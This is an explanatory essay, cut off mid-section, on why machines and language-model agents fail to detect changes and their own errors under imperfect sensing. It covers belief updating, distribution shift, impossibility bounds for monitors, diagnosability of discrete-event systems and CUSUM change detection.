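# Why AI systems miss environmental change and their own errors when sensing is imperfect

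## What must a system sense to know that something is wrong?

An automated decision system is a machine or program that picks its next action without a person approving each one. Examples include thermostats, driver-assistance software, a bank's credit model and language-model agents (programs in which a model such as Claude or GPT carries out a task by calling software tools). All of them rely on information about the world, such as sensor readings, database rows or tool outputs. If that information is wrong or leaves out something important, the system can carry on as before even though conditions have changed or its last action has failed. US regulators have looked for this pattern in Tesla crashes in sun glare and fog. Control engineers have worked on the problem for decades as "fault detection". Machine-learning researchers mostly encounter it as "drift", a slow or sudden mismatch between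 a model and the data it receives.

For a machine, "noticing" can only mean that some signal or output differs when something is wrong. What a machine can notice therefore depends heavily on what information reaches it.

### The decision loop

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave artificial intelligence its usual description of the situation, drawing on older operations research. Their example is a robot in an office building. Its moves sometimes fail, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Where the robot really is, they treat as a hidden state. What it receives is an observation. From its observations and past actions it keeps a belief, a probability for each place it might be, and it chooses an action on the strength of that belief. The action changes the world, a new observation arrives, and the belief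 moves again:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief and b′ is the new one. T is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of then receiving observation o. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability the system assigned to this observation before receiving it, so a lower value means a more surprising observation.

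A robot in a row of four cells illustrates the formula. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each cell other than the goal. After it tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal, its belief that it is in the rightmost cell has risen from 0.33 to 0.74, even though both observations were the same.

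Suppose the motor is dead and the robot has stayed in the left-most cell. The observations are the same as before, so the belief is too. It assigns a probability of 0.74 to a cell the robot never reached, rising to 0.85 after one more attempt. None of the observations is improbable enough to look odd. This can happen because Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The formula accounts for the uncertainty described by T and O, but T does not include the possibility of a dead motor.

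Many deployed systems compute no explicit belief, so an observer has to infer one from how they act. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for language-model agents, with the agent's memory of earlier steps serving as the belief.

### A cold store with one thermometer

A hypothetical cold store is meant to keep food at 4°C. Its controller reads a single thermometer beside the cooling outlet and runs the compressor harder when the reading rises. Someone leaves the loading door open, and the far shelves warm to 12°C. But cold air from the outlet keeps the thermometer at about 4°C, so the controller detects no error.

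Nothing has broken. The thermometer accurately measures the air that touches it, the compressor runs as commanded, and the software has no bugs.

The same warm shelves could have had other causes, and people often confuse three questions about them. The first is whether the world has changed, as it did when the door was open. The second is whether the sensors are still reliable. Ice might have formed on the thermometer, so that it would read 4°C whatever the temperature. The third is whether the last action had its intended effect. The controller might have signaled for more cooling when the fan that should carry cold air down the room had stopped. The display could show 4°C in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

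*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a valve fault and a gauge fault separately in an acetone plant, where a controller holds the reactor at 3.0 bar by venting hydrogen. In one scenario, the vent valve degrades until it can open only to 20%. The pressure rises, the gauge shows the rise, and the controller commands a wider opening than the valve can reach. In another, the gauge starts to read 1.2 bar low, so the controller closes a working vent valve. If it brought the reading back to 3.0 bar, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the plant's protective system cuts the heating. An operator should therefore trust the gauge in the first scenario but not in the second.

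The simulator also records what each valve or pump actually did, separately from the commands from the controller, the supervising agent and the safety layer. Outside a simulation, there is often no record of what the device actually did. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) uses recordings of two pumps, where the software receives the pump commands and tank levels but not the flow the pumps delivered. The method learns from healthy recordings how much each command normally changes the sensor readings, then checks whether the commands still have that effect. It identified the faulty pump in 113 of 120 simulated recordings where one pump had lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness.

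Two of Niggemann's caveats apply well beyond pumps. First, a sensor error can look like a weakened pump. Second, if the commands barely vary, his software cannot estimate their effects, so a compressor that runs at one steady speed all night gives little evidence about whether it would still respond to a new command. The software then returns "not determined" rather than "no detected change". Niggemann warns that even "no detected change" does not establish that the plant is healthy.

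Work on language-model agents tends not to separate changes in the world from failed actions. Wang and colleagues sorted failed trajectories (the recorded steps of an agent's run) into seven categories, one of which covers failures to detect a changed environment. That category includes a changed world, where an agent keeps using a database's old column names after they have been changed. It also includes a failed action, where an agent receives a "permission denied" error and continues as if its command had worked. Re-reading the database's layout would help the first agent but not the second.

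### Explicit and silent failures

The permission error is an explicit failure because it produced an error message. In a silent failure, there is no message and the outputs look normal. The open door is a silent failure, but a snapped thermometer cable is an explicit one if the controller shows a fault code. The renamed columns can cause either kind, since one query may crash while another runs and returns wrong numbers.

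In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues drew this distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output at all, which is likely to confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how much explicit error messages help language models notice faults. He injected faults into the tools of six models during tasks such as travel booking and file handling. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. The second figure overstates how well they detected the faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected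 fault. Some of those reports were correct, since the test environments produce real errors of their own. When the value was wrong but plausible, the tool had worked properly and only its reply was false, so the fault was strictly a sensor fault.

### When the inputs change and when the answers change

For a predictive model, the first of the cold-store questions, whether the world has changed, can be stated more exactly. The model learns from past cases how inputs X relate to correct answers Y, which researchers call labels. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it now receives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, splits the joint probability into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), and classifies shifts by which factor changed.

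In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. In concept shift, the inputs look the same, but the right answers for them, P(Y | X), change. In label shift, the mix of answers changes but each kind of case looks the same as before, as when a supplier starts sending more spoiled crates that look just like earlier spoiled ones.

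Suppose the cold store's owner adds a model that predicts whether the food is fit to sell from the thermometer reading and the compressor's running time. A heatwave makes the compressor run longer, which is a covariate shift, and a monitor of the inputs can detect it. The open door causes a concept shift, because a reading of 4°C used to mean good food and now means bad food, although the readings themselves have not changed. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) states that if the inputs keep their distribution and only their relation to the answers changes, nobody can detect the change without collecting labels. In the cold store, someone would have to walk to the far shelves and check the food, probably too late to save it.

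But whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on what the system measures. If the model also receives the door's position from a switch, the same evening becomes a covariate shift, because "door open for hours" is a rare input and the rule linking door, temperature and spoilage hasn't changed. Many apparent changes in the rule are probably changes in an input that nobody recorded, which is a reason to consider sensors before more sophisticated models.

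### Alarms and delay

A monitor is any procedure that reads observations or internal signals and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Suppose the owner hangs a second thermometer at the far shelves and sets the alarm at 7°C. A noon delivery lets in warm air for five minutes and sets off a false alarm, although the food is fine. One night the door stands slightly open and the shelves sit at 6.5°C until morning. The food spoils but no alarm sounds, which is a missed detection. On another night the door opens wide at 22:00 and the alarm sounds at 22:40, a detection delay of forty minutes. Lowering the threshold to 6°C would catch the missed case and shorten the delay, but it would also cause more false alarms at noon.

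Frequent checks make false alarms harder to control. Niggemann's monitor checked each recording fourteen times, one minute apart. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, about half of all healthy recordings would trigger at least one. He therefore took the highest score from each healthy recording and set the alarm level from those scores, so that the 5% target applied to the whole recording. This method needs at least 19 healthy recordings to reach a 5% target. With fewer, it returns "not determined". The monitor's first check also came seven minutes after the fault began, so it could not have detected the fault sooner in that test.

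### Why a good test score says little about noticing errors

Suppose the cold store passed a year of trials with the door shut, and the far shelves always stayed within half a degree of the thermometer reading. Those trials provide no information about what happens to the shelves when the door is open. A more precise controller would not help either, because it would only hold the outlet closer to 4.0°C while the food spoiled. A system can do its task well and still be unable to detect its errors. Detection requires a signal that differs when the task goes wrong, and for some errors one can prove that no such signal exists.

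*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models that answer factual questions. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right. Model B gets 80% right, but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A is more accurate, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but that confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers because it is the same for every answer. Anyone using Model B can throw out the wrong answers by discarding everything marked 60%.

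Real models differ in this way too. In Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), twenty language models answered test questions and chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. A model's score is the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdrew. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on this score. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy but second on the score, at 31.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, sixth for accuracy, scored −1.0, so its withdrawals were essentially unrelated to its mistakes. DeepSeek R1, which the rankings leave out, withdrew over 90% of its answers on tasks where every answer was correct.

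The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that more accurate models are worse at flagging their errors. Each model took the battery only once, and Cacioli later withdrew the perfect inverse ranking of four small models that early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported. His automatic scorer had marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. With the labels corrected, the rank correlation between accuracy and error-flagging was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise found only an imperfect link between the two abilities across vision and language models. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's confidence will expose its mistakes, so anyone who needs a model that flags its errors has to measure that ability separately.

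Ordinary software tests have a related weakness, since they cover only the failures someone has already thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of silent failures in a language-model agent system in daily use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks stopped 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones, and the best way to detect failures was for a person to read the output.

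### Adapting without noticing, and the reverse

A system can adapt to a change without detecting it. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) uses the term "blind adaptation" for updating a model on all new data, whether or not anything has changed. In informed adaptation, the model is updated only after a detector reports a change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) finds blind adaptation useful for gradual shifts but time-consuming.

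Continually relearning what is normal can be harmful when the goal is to catch faults. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) rejects this approach for turbines because the model will learn failures as normal too. Similarly, if a cold-store monitor reset its baseline every night, then after a week with the door ajar it would accept 9°C on the far shelves as normal.

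Feedback control is designed to correct for disturbances without identifying them. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water in their plant 3 K warmer, the pressure in the distillation column moved by at most 0.011 bar, because the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%. The valve position revealed far more about the disturbance than the pressure did, which is why the plant's monitor reads the eight controller outputs as well as 34 process measurements. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tested fault detectors on a laboratory helicopter, makes the general point that feedback weakens a fault's visible effect and so makes the fault harder to detect.

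Kraishan found a similar split in language models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their task recovery rate was no different. A changed plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent registered the fault, and a benchmark that records only task success would miss the difference between the two kinds of model.

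Conversely, a system may detect a problem that it cannot fix. In four of the acetone plant's twenty scenarios, the condenser loses most of its cooling, and an offline search through single actions available to the supervising agent found none that would have saved the plant. Even if a monitor raised the alarm immediately, the plant would still stop. Similarly, a warning from the far-shelf thermometer would help little if the store were locked for the night and nobody were on call.

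## When can no monitor tell that something is wrong?

Even a smarter monitor would not have caught the open door in the cold store if the thermometer read the same whether the door was open or shut. The same limit applies to every monitor of every system, because a monitor cannot distinguish between conditions that give it identical readings.

### Two worlds with the same readings

A monitor cannot distinguish a healthy world from a faulty one if its sensors give exactly the same readings in both. It uses those readings to decide whether to sound an alarm, so it makes the same decision in both worlds. It will therefore either raise a false alarm in the healthy world or miss the fault in the other. More computing power, better software or a larger model would not help, because the readings would still be identical.

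Randomness does not help either. Suppose the monitor flips a weighted coin and sounds the alarm 30% of the time. It does this in both worlds, so it has a 30% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of a miss. These two probabilities add up to 100% however the coin is weighted.

Acting on the world is a more promising way to detect the fault. A system that receives the same readings takes the same first action in both worlds, but the action might have different effects. If the next readings differ, the fault becomes detectable. For a system that acts, the argument therefore holds only if the two worlds keep giving the same readings under every action the system actually takes. That condition is nearly met for Niggemann's pumps when their commands barely vary.

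A monitor can also be right simply because the problem is common. If the door is open on half of all nights, an alarm that sounds every evening might be worthwhile. But that alarm only reflects how often the door is open and gives no information about whether it is open tonight.

### Readings that differ a little

Real sensors are noisy, and a fault usually shifts their readings, but not enough to be unmistakable. A graded version of the two-worlds argument covers this case, and it requires a measure of how much the readings differ between the two worlds.

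A set of possible readings, such as "everything above 4.5°C", can have different probabilities in the healthy world and the faulty one. The total variation distance is the largest such difference across all sets of readings. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 1 when some set of readings always occurs in one world and never in the other (Nobel, 2023, *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*).

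The bound follows almost immediately. An alarm rule amounts to a choice of the set A of readings that set off the alarm. The false-alarm probability is the healthy world's probability of A, and the miss probability is 1 minus the faulty world's probability of A. Their sum is therefore 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities of A, and by definition that gap cannot exceed the total variation distance:

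false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − total variation distance

*Le Cam's Method* (Kandasamy, Jia and Yang, 2024) also proves that a monitor minimizes the sum by sounding the alarm whenever the reading is more probable in the faulty world than in the healthy one.

Suppose a thermometer's readings form a bell curve around 4°C normally and around 5°C after a fault, with noise (the standard deviation) of 1°C. *Le Cam's method*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the distance between two bell curves of equal width as 1 − 2Q(s/2), where s is the shift divided by the noise and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With s = 1 the distance is 0.38, so on a single reading the rates of false alarms and missed faults sum to at least 1 − 0.38, or about 0.62. The best rule puts the threshold at 4.5°C and is wrong 31% of the time whether or not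 there is a fault. With noise of 2°C, the distance falls to 0.20 and the sum rises to at least about 0.80. Without a thermometer, the sum is 1.

These are lower limits on the sum of the false alarm and miss rates, and the sum for a usable alarm is often higher. Most owners would not tolerate false alarms on 31% of healthy readings. Raising the threshold to about 5.6°C reduces false alarms to 5%, but the monitor then misses 74% of faulty readings. With the noisier thermometer, a monitor held to the same 5% false alarm rate misses 87%.

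More readings help if their errors are independent. Averaging m of them multiplies s by the square root of m, which gives these lowest possible sums for the same 1°C rise:

| Independent readings | Noise of 1°C | Noise of 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 64 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

The independence condition matters a lot. If the thermometer has drifted 1°C low, sixty-four readings of a 5°C room will average 4°C, the same as sixty-four readings of a healthy room. Repetition also can't create a difference where there was none. Nobel gives the inequality behind this. For independent readings, the total variation distance of the whole series is at most the sum of the distances for each reading, so if every reading has a distance of zero, the series does too.

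Processing the readings cannot create a difference either. Nobel states that no function of the data, even a randomized one, can increase the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a related measure that is also zero exactly when two distributions match. A filter or neural network between the sensor and the alarm can make an existing difference easier to use, or remove it.

### Which faults a log can reveal

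Engineers can often determine in advance whether a fault is detectable in a machine with a limited number of states. They model the machine as a discrete-event system, which lists its states and the events that move it from one to another. Some events appear in the log and others, including the faults, do not.

*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) defines a diagnoser as a monitor that never raises a false alarm and always reports a fault within some fixed number of steps. A system is diagnosable if it has a diagnoser. It is not diagnosable exactly when, for every number of steps, some run continues at least that long after a fault and still produces the same log as a healthy run. This extends the two-worlds argument to monitors that can wait before deciding. A system can still be diagnosable if its faulty runs look healthy for a while, as long as there is a fixed limit on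 how long the resemblance can last.

To check whether a fault is diagnosable, engineers run two copies of the model side by side. The fault can occur in only one of them. Unlogged events can happen in either copy at any time, but both must produce the same log. If the two copies can keep running forever with matching logs after the fault occurs, the fault is not diagnosable.

A hypothetical sorting arm shows how the test works. The arm logs "pick" when it closes its gripper on a parcel and "place" when it opens the gripper over a bin. The gripper can break while it is empty, which leaves no log entry. The arm then keeps making and logging the same motions, but without holding a parcel. The test compares two copies of the arm that both start ready to pick. The first copy breaks, and the second stays sound. Both log "pick" and then "place", which returns them to the states they were in just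 after the break. They can repeat this loop forever, so no monitor of this log can detect the broken gripper.

Now suppose the bin logs "full" once two parcels have dropped into it, and the arm waits for the bin to empty before it picks again. If the gripper breaks when the bin is empty, both copies log "pick, place, pick, place". The sound copy must then log "full", but the broken copy's bin is still empty, so that copy can only log another "pick". The copies have no next entry in common, so the joint run stops. If the gripper breaks with one parcel already in the bin, the run stops two entries sooner. The fault is therefore diagnosable, because a third "pick" without a "full" proves that the gripper has broken and comes at most five entries after the break.

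The test takes little computation. A model with 20 states has at most 400 pairs to examine, and Cassez notes that the test runs in polynomial time. Building the complete diagnoser beforehand can take much more, because it may need an entry for every set of states the machine might be in, and 20 states have about a million such sets. Yin's *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes the usual way to avoid this, which is to keep only the current set while the machine runs and update it after each logged event.

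The test cannot account for a fault that was left out of the model, because the fault is in neither copy. The dead motor was missing from the office robot's equations in the same way. The classic versions of the test also assume that the machine never halts and never runs forever without logging anything. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that they usually do not work without those two assumptions. The sensors may also be unreliable. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) handles this by treating the sensors' behavior as part of each run, subject to a stated constraint on how they can go wrong. The looser that constraint, the more fault-free runs can look like a faulty one.

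### Late verdicts and missing verdicts

Small changes in what the log contains can decide whether a fault is diagnosable. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, compares four imaginary systems that emit the signal p at every step while healthy and can suffer one hidden error:

| After the error | Detectable? |
|---|---|
| p continues briefly, then r appears forever | Yes, two steps after the error |
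| p continues forever | Never |
| p is absent for one step, then continues forever | Yes, at once |
| p continues for any finite time, then r appears forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

Bollig's observer can treat the missing p as evidence only because it counts the steps. Without a clock, it could not distinguish a log with one p missing from any other log of p's. In the last system, every error is eventually detected, but no single deadline covers them all, so the system does not meet Cassez's definition of diagnosable. Such a monitor cannot guarantee that an owner who has to act within an hour of a fault will learn of it in time.

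Bollig proves that a single observer can always establish a fault within D steps if and only if, at any moment in a fault-free run, it can establish that the system was healthy D steps earlier. This equivalence no longer holds when several observers each see only part of the system. In a version of one of Bollig's examples, a healthy start lights exactly one of two lamps and a faulty start lights neither. Two guards each watch one lamp and do not communicate. After a healthy start, the guard who sees the lit lamp can tell that the system is healthy. After a faulty start, each guard sees a dark lamp and cannot rule out that the other one is lit. Neither guard can confirm the fault alone, but they could if they compared what they saw.

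A monitor can't settle some requirements even when every event is visible, because a world where the requirement holds and a world where it fails may differ only in the future. Bollig's monitors return true, false or unknown, and "unknown" can be the only correct answer. For example, no finite record can prove or refute the requirement that every parcel is eventually delivered, because a parcel that has been missing for a month may still arrive, and the next parcel may not arrive even if all the earlier ones did. Researchers call a requirement monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite sequence of further events would settle it. "Every parcel arrives within 24 hours" is monitorable, since one late parcel refutes it. Engineers can often make an unmonitorable requirement monitorable by adding a deadline like this.

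### Learned models without labels

The two-worlds argument also applies to learned models, though they rarely come with a list of states to pair up. It explains why a monitor can't detect a pure concept shift without labels. If the monitor receives only inputs, their distribution is the same before and after the shift, so the total variation distance is 0 and the monitor's error rates sum to at least 1. Adding the model's predictions or confidence scores doesn't help, because the model computes them from the inputs. The same is true of the explanations of individual predictions that Mougan Navarro (2025) uses for monitoring in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. His thesis concerns the period before any outcomes arrive, when he says a model's performance is often impossible to calculate.

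When the inputs do change, a monitor can detect the change, but it still has to work out whether the model has become less accurate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without new labels, the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if some assumption about the shift is enough to identify the new relation between inputs and correct answers. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and their labels and of the distribution of the new inputs. For an arbitrary classifier, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

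A hypothetical clinic uses software that flags a patient as ill whenever a blood marker is high. In the original data, 100 of every 1,000 patients were ill. The marker was high in 90 of those 100 and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so the software was right about 900 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 90%. This month, the marker is high in 500 of 1,000 patients, and nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

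Perhaps there is an outbreak. This would be a label shift, in which more patients are ill but ill and healthy patients look the way they always did. If 500 patients were ill, 450 of them would have a high marker, and so would 50 of the 500 healthy patients, which accounts for all 500 high readings. The software would be right about 450 ill and 450 healthy patients, so its accuracy would still be 90%.

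The clinic may instead have started seeing a group of people in whom high markers are common, while a high marker still means illness half the time. This would be a covariate shift. The software would now be right about 250 of the 500 patients with high markers and about 494 of the 500 with low ones, so its accuracy would have dropped to 74%.

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so any method that correctly reports 90% in the outbreak must wrongly report 90% for the new group of patients. Garg and colleagues build the same conflict from two bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They also propose a practical estimator, which they say must fail on some shifts too.

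If either assumption is true, one can recover the estimate by reweighting the old labelled cases. Under covariate shift, one weights each case by how much more common its input has become. This also requires that every new input could have occurred in the old data, because reweighting can't make up for a kind of case that has no labels. Under label shift, one weights each case by how much more common its answer has become, which one can infer from the new inputs.

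### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is for the system to recognize inputs unlike anything in its training data and decline to answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from familiar examples, but the unfamiliar inputs it has to catch could be anything.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a single learning algorithm can reliably approach the best achievable error as its training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some broad class. No algorithm can do this if the class contains all combinations. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can then overlap, and it is impossible to tell for certain from an input in the overlap which source it came from.

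Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Their theorem for separate data shows this for detectors of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a family of rules can fit), provided they can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Neural networks generally have this limited flexibility. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. Two worlds can again produce the same training set, with a given gap holding familiar inputs in one and unfamiliar inputs in the other.

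The result does not depend on where the detector puts its threshold. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for AUC in an extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half.

Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. For fully connected neural networks and separate data, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many images that the guarantee is of little use with a training set of realistic size. More usefully, the theory supports detection when images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. The papers' practical advice is that "we should not expect a universally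 working algorithm".

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that separation alone is insufficient, even if the detector can use any rule and the size of the training set is not fixed in advance. The paper also shows that detection is possible when there is a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

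The number of examples the detector needs depends on how widely the familiar inputs spread. If they all lie within a region of known size, one training-set size suffices for every case. If not, the detector still succeeds eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need. This resembles Bollig's error that always becomes apparent but can take arbitrarily long to do so. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the same two results without requiring a minimum gap if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly enough.

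### Are the worst cases contrived?

These theorems may be too pessimistic about practice, because they cover every distribution in a very large class, and real distributions aren't chosen to defeat a monitor. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri think this may be because real data and the benchmarks have helpful properties, such as separation, and because the methods face average cases rather than the worst cases the theorems assume.

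The objection is strongest against the results on unfamiliar inputs, because those theorems rule out a universal detector, which few people need. A factory camera that has to detect a glove on a conveyor belt of bottles probably satisfies the separation condition, so the theorems don't count against installing it. They do give reason to doubt that its success with gloves will carry over to a hairline crack in a bottle.

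This objection is much weaker against the results on accuracy. The clinic example relies on everyday events, an outbreak or a new group of patients, rather than strange distributions. Garg and colleagues likewise stress that the impossibility arises "even in non-contrived settings". The two worlds also don't have to match exactly. A 1°C rise under 2°C of noise is ordinary, and a single reading is then only slightly better than having no thermometer. The objection doesn't apply to discrete-event systems, because the side-by-side test checks the particular machine rather than the worst one imaginable.

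These theorems don't establish how often deployed systems meet a change that their data cannot reveal. In practice, much depends on whether someone has good reason to assume one kind of shift over another, and that reason has to come from outside the unlabelled data, which fit both assumptions equally well. At the clinic, a public-health notice about an outbreak would be one such reason. Testing twenty of the patients with high markers would provide a better one, since about eighteen of them should be ill if there is an outbreak and about ten if there is not.

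## How quickly can a change be detected through noisy sensors?

Sixty-four independent readings are enough to tell a 4°C room from a 5°C one almost perfectly if someone has already decided which readings to examine. In live monitoring, the right readings aren't known in advance because a fault can begin at any moment. Averaging too many readings hides the fault because most of them come from before it began, while averaging too few leaves enough noise to hide it.

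Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The readings follow one probability distribution, f₀, until some unknown moment, and another, f₁, from then on. After each reading, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next reading. Waiting adds to the detection delay, but an alarm based on less evidence is more likely to be false. Since a monitor may run for years, engineers usually measure how often it raises false alarms by the average number of readings before it raises one when nothing has changed.

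### The CUSUM rule

The oldest approach, Walter Shewhart's control chart, checks each reading separately and triggers an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. It is slow to detect small changes. Suppose the temperature rises from 4°C to 5°C and the noise is 1°C. If false alarms are to occur only once every 10,000 readings on average, the upper limit has to be about 7.7°C. After the rise, only about one reading in 300 exceeds that limit, so the average delay is about 300 readings.

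In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings, a method now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Each reading x gets a score, the logarithm of f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x), which is positive if the reading is more probable after the change than before it. The monitor adds each score to a running total W, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and sounds the alarm when it reaches a threshold b:

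Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ) ÷ f₀(xₙ)])

For a rise from 4°C to 5°C with 1°C of noise, the score is simply x − 4.5. Here is a run with a threshold of 3, in which the temperature rises just before the fifth reading:

| Reading | Temperature (°C) | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
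| 6 | 4.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 5.9 | +1.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 5.6 | +1.1 | 3.4 (alarm) |

None of these readings would have crossed the 7.7°C limit. CUSUM works because the average score changes sign, from −0.5 before the rise to +0.5 after it. The reset is just as important because, without it, 1,000 healthy readings would lower the total to about −500, and it would then take about 1,000 faulty readings to bring the total back to zero.

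A threshold of 3 is too low for real use. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, prove that for a broad family of such rules, a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least eᵇ readings before a false alarm. A threshold of 3 therefore guarantees an average of only about 20 readings. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 takes a threshold of about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000.

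### The smallest possible delay

How fast the total climbs after a change depends on how different the two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this as the average score of a reading taken after the change:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log[f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)] dx

For two bell curves of equal width, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats, is half the square of the ratio between the shift and the noise's standard deviation. A 1°C rise therefore gives 0.5 nats per reading when the noise is 1°C, but only 0.125 nats when it is 2°C.

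If γ is the required average number of readings before a false alarm, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is roughly

log γ ÷ D(f₁‖f₀)

Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, trace this result through three proofs. No rule has the shortest delay for every starting time of the fault, so in 1971 Gary Lorden judged each rule by its worst-case delay over all starting times and all earlier readings. He proved that the formula holds as false alarms become very rare, and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any false alarm rate. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the formula to readings that depend on one another. CUSUM's worst case is a fault that begins when the total is at zero, because a higher total is already closer to the alarm threshold.

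The formula gives these delays, in readings, for the 1°C rise:

| Average readings before a false alarm | Noise of 1°C | Noise of 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 74 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 111 |

At one reading a minute, 10,000 readings take about a week, so an owner who tolerates one false alarm a week would wait about 18 minutes to detect a change with the better thermometer and 74 with the worse one. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half, whereas doubling the noise quadruples it. Reducing sensor noise therefore usually speeds up detection more than accepting more false alarms does.

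These figures are approximate and too high. A more precise calculation, which allows for the total overshooting its threshold, gives about 15 and 49 readings instead of 18 and 74. If the divergence is zero, as when the thermometer sits beside the cooling outlet, the formula gives an infinite delay.

Some signals carry far more evidence per observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to the moment when a language model starts to make things up, and estimates a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) from 33 measured features. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula would give a delay of about 1.3 tokens. That is probably optimistic, because the estimate treats the features as independent and normally distributed, and overlapping features carry less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

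### Sounding the alarm at a given probability

If the owner knows roughly how often faults begin, the monitor can calculate the probability that one has already begun. Albert Shiryaev's rule does this and sounds the alarm when the probability passes a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the update in two steps. If p is the current probability and ρ is the chance that a fault begins before the next reading, the monitor first allows for a new fault:

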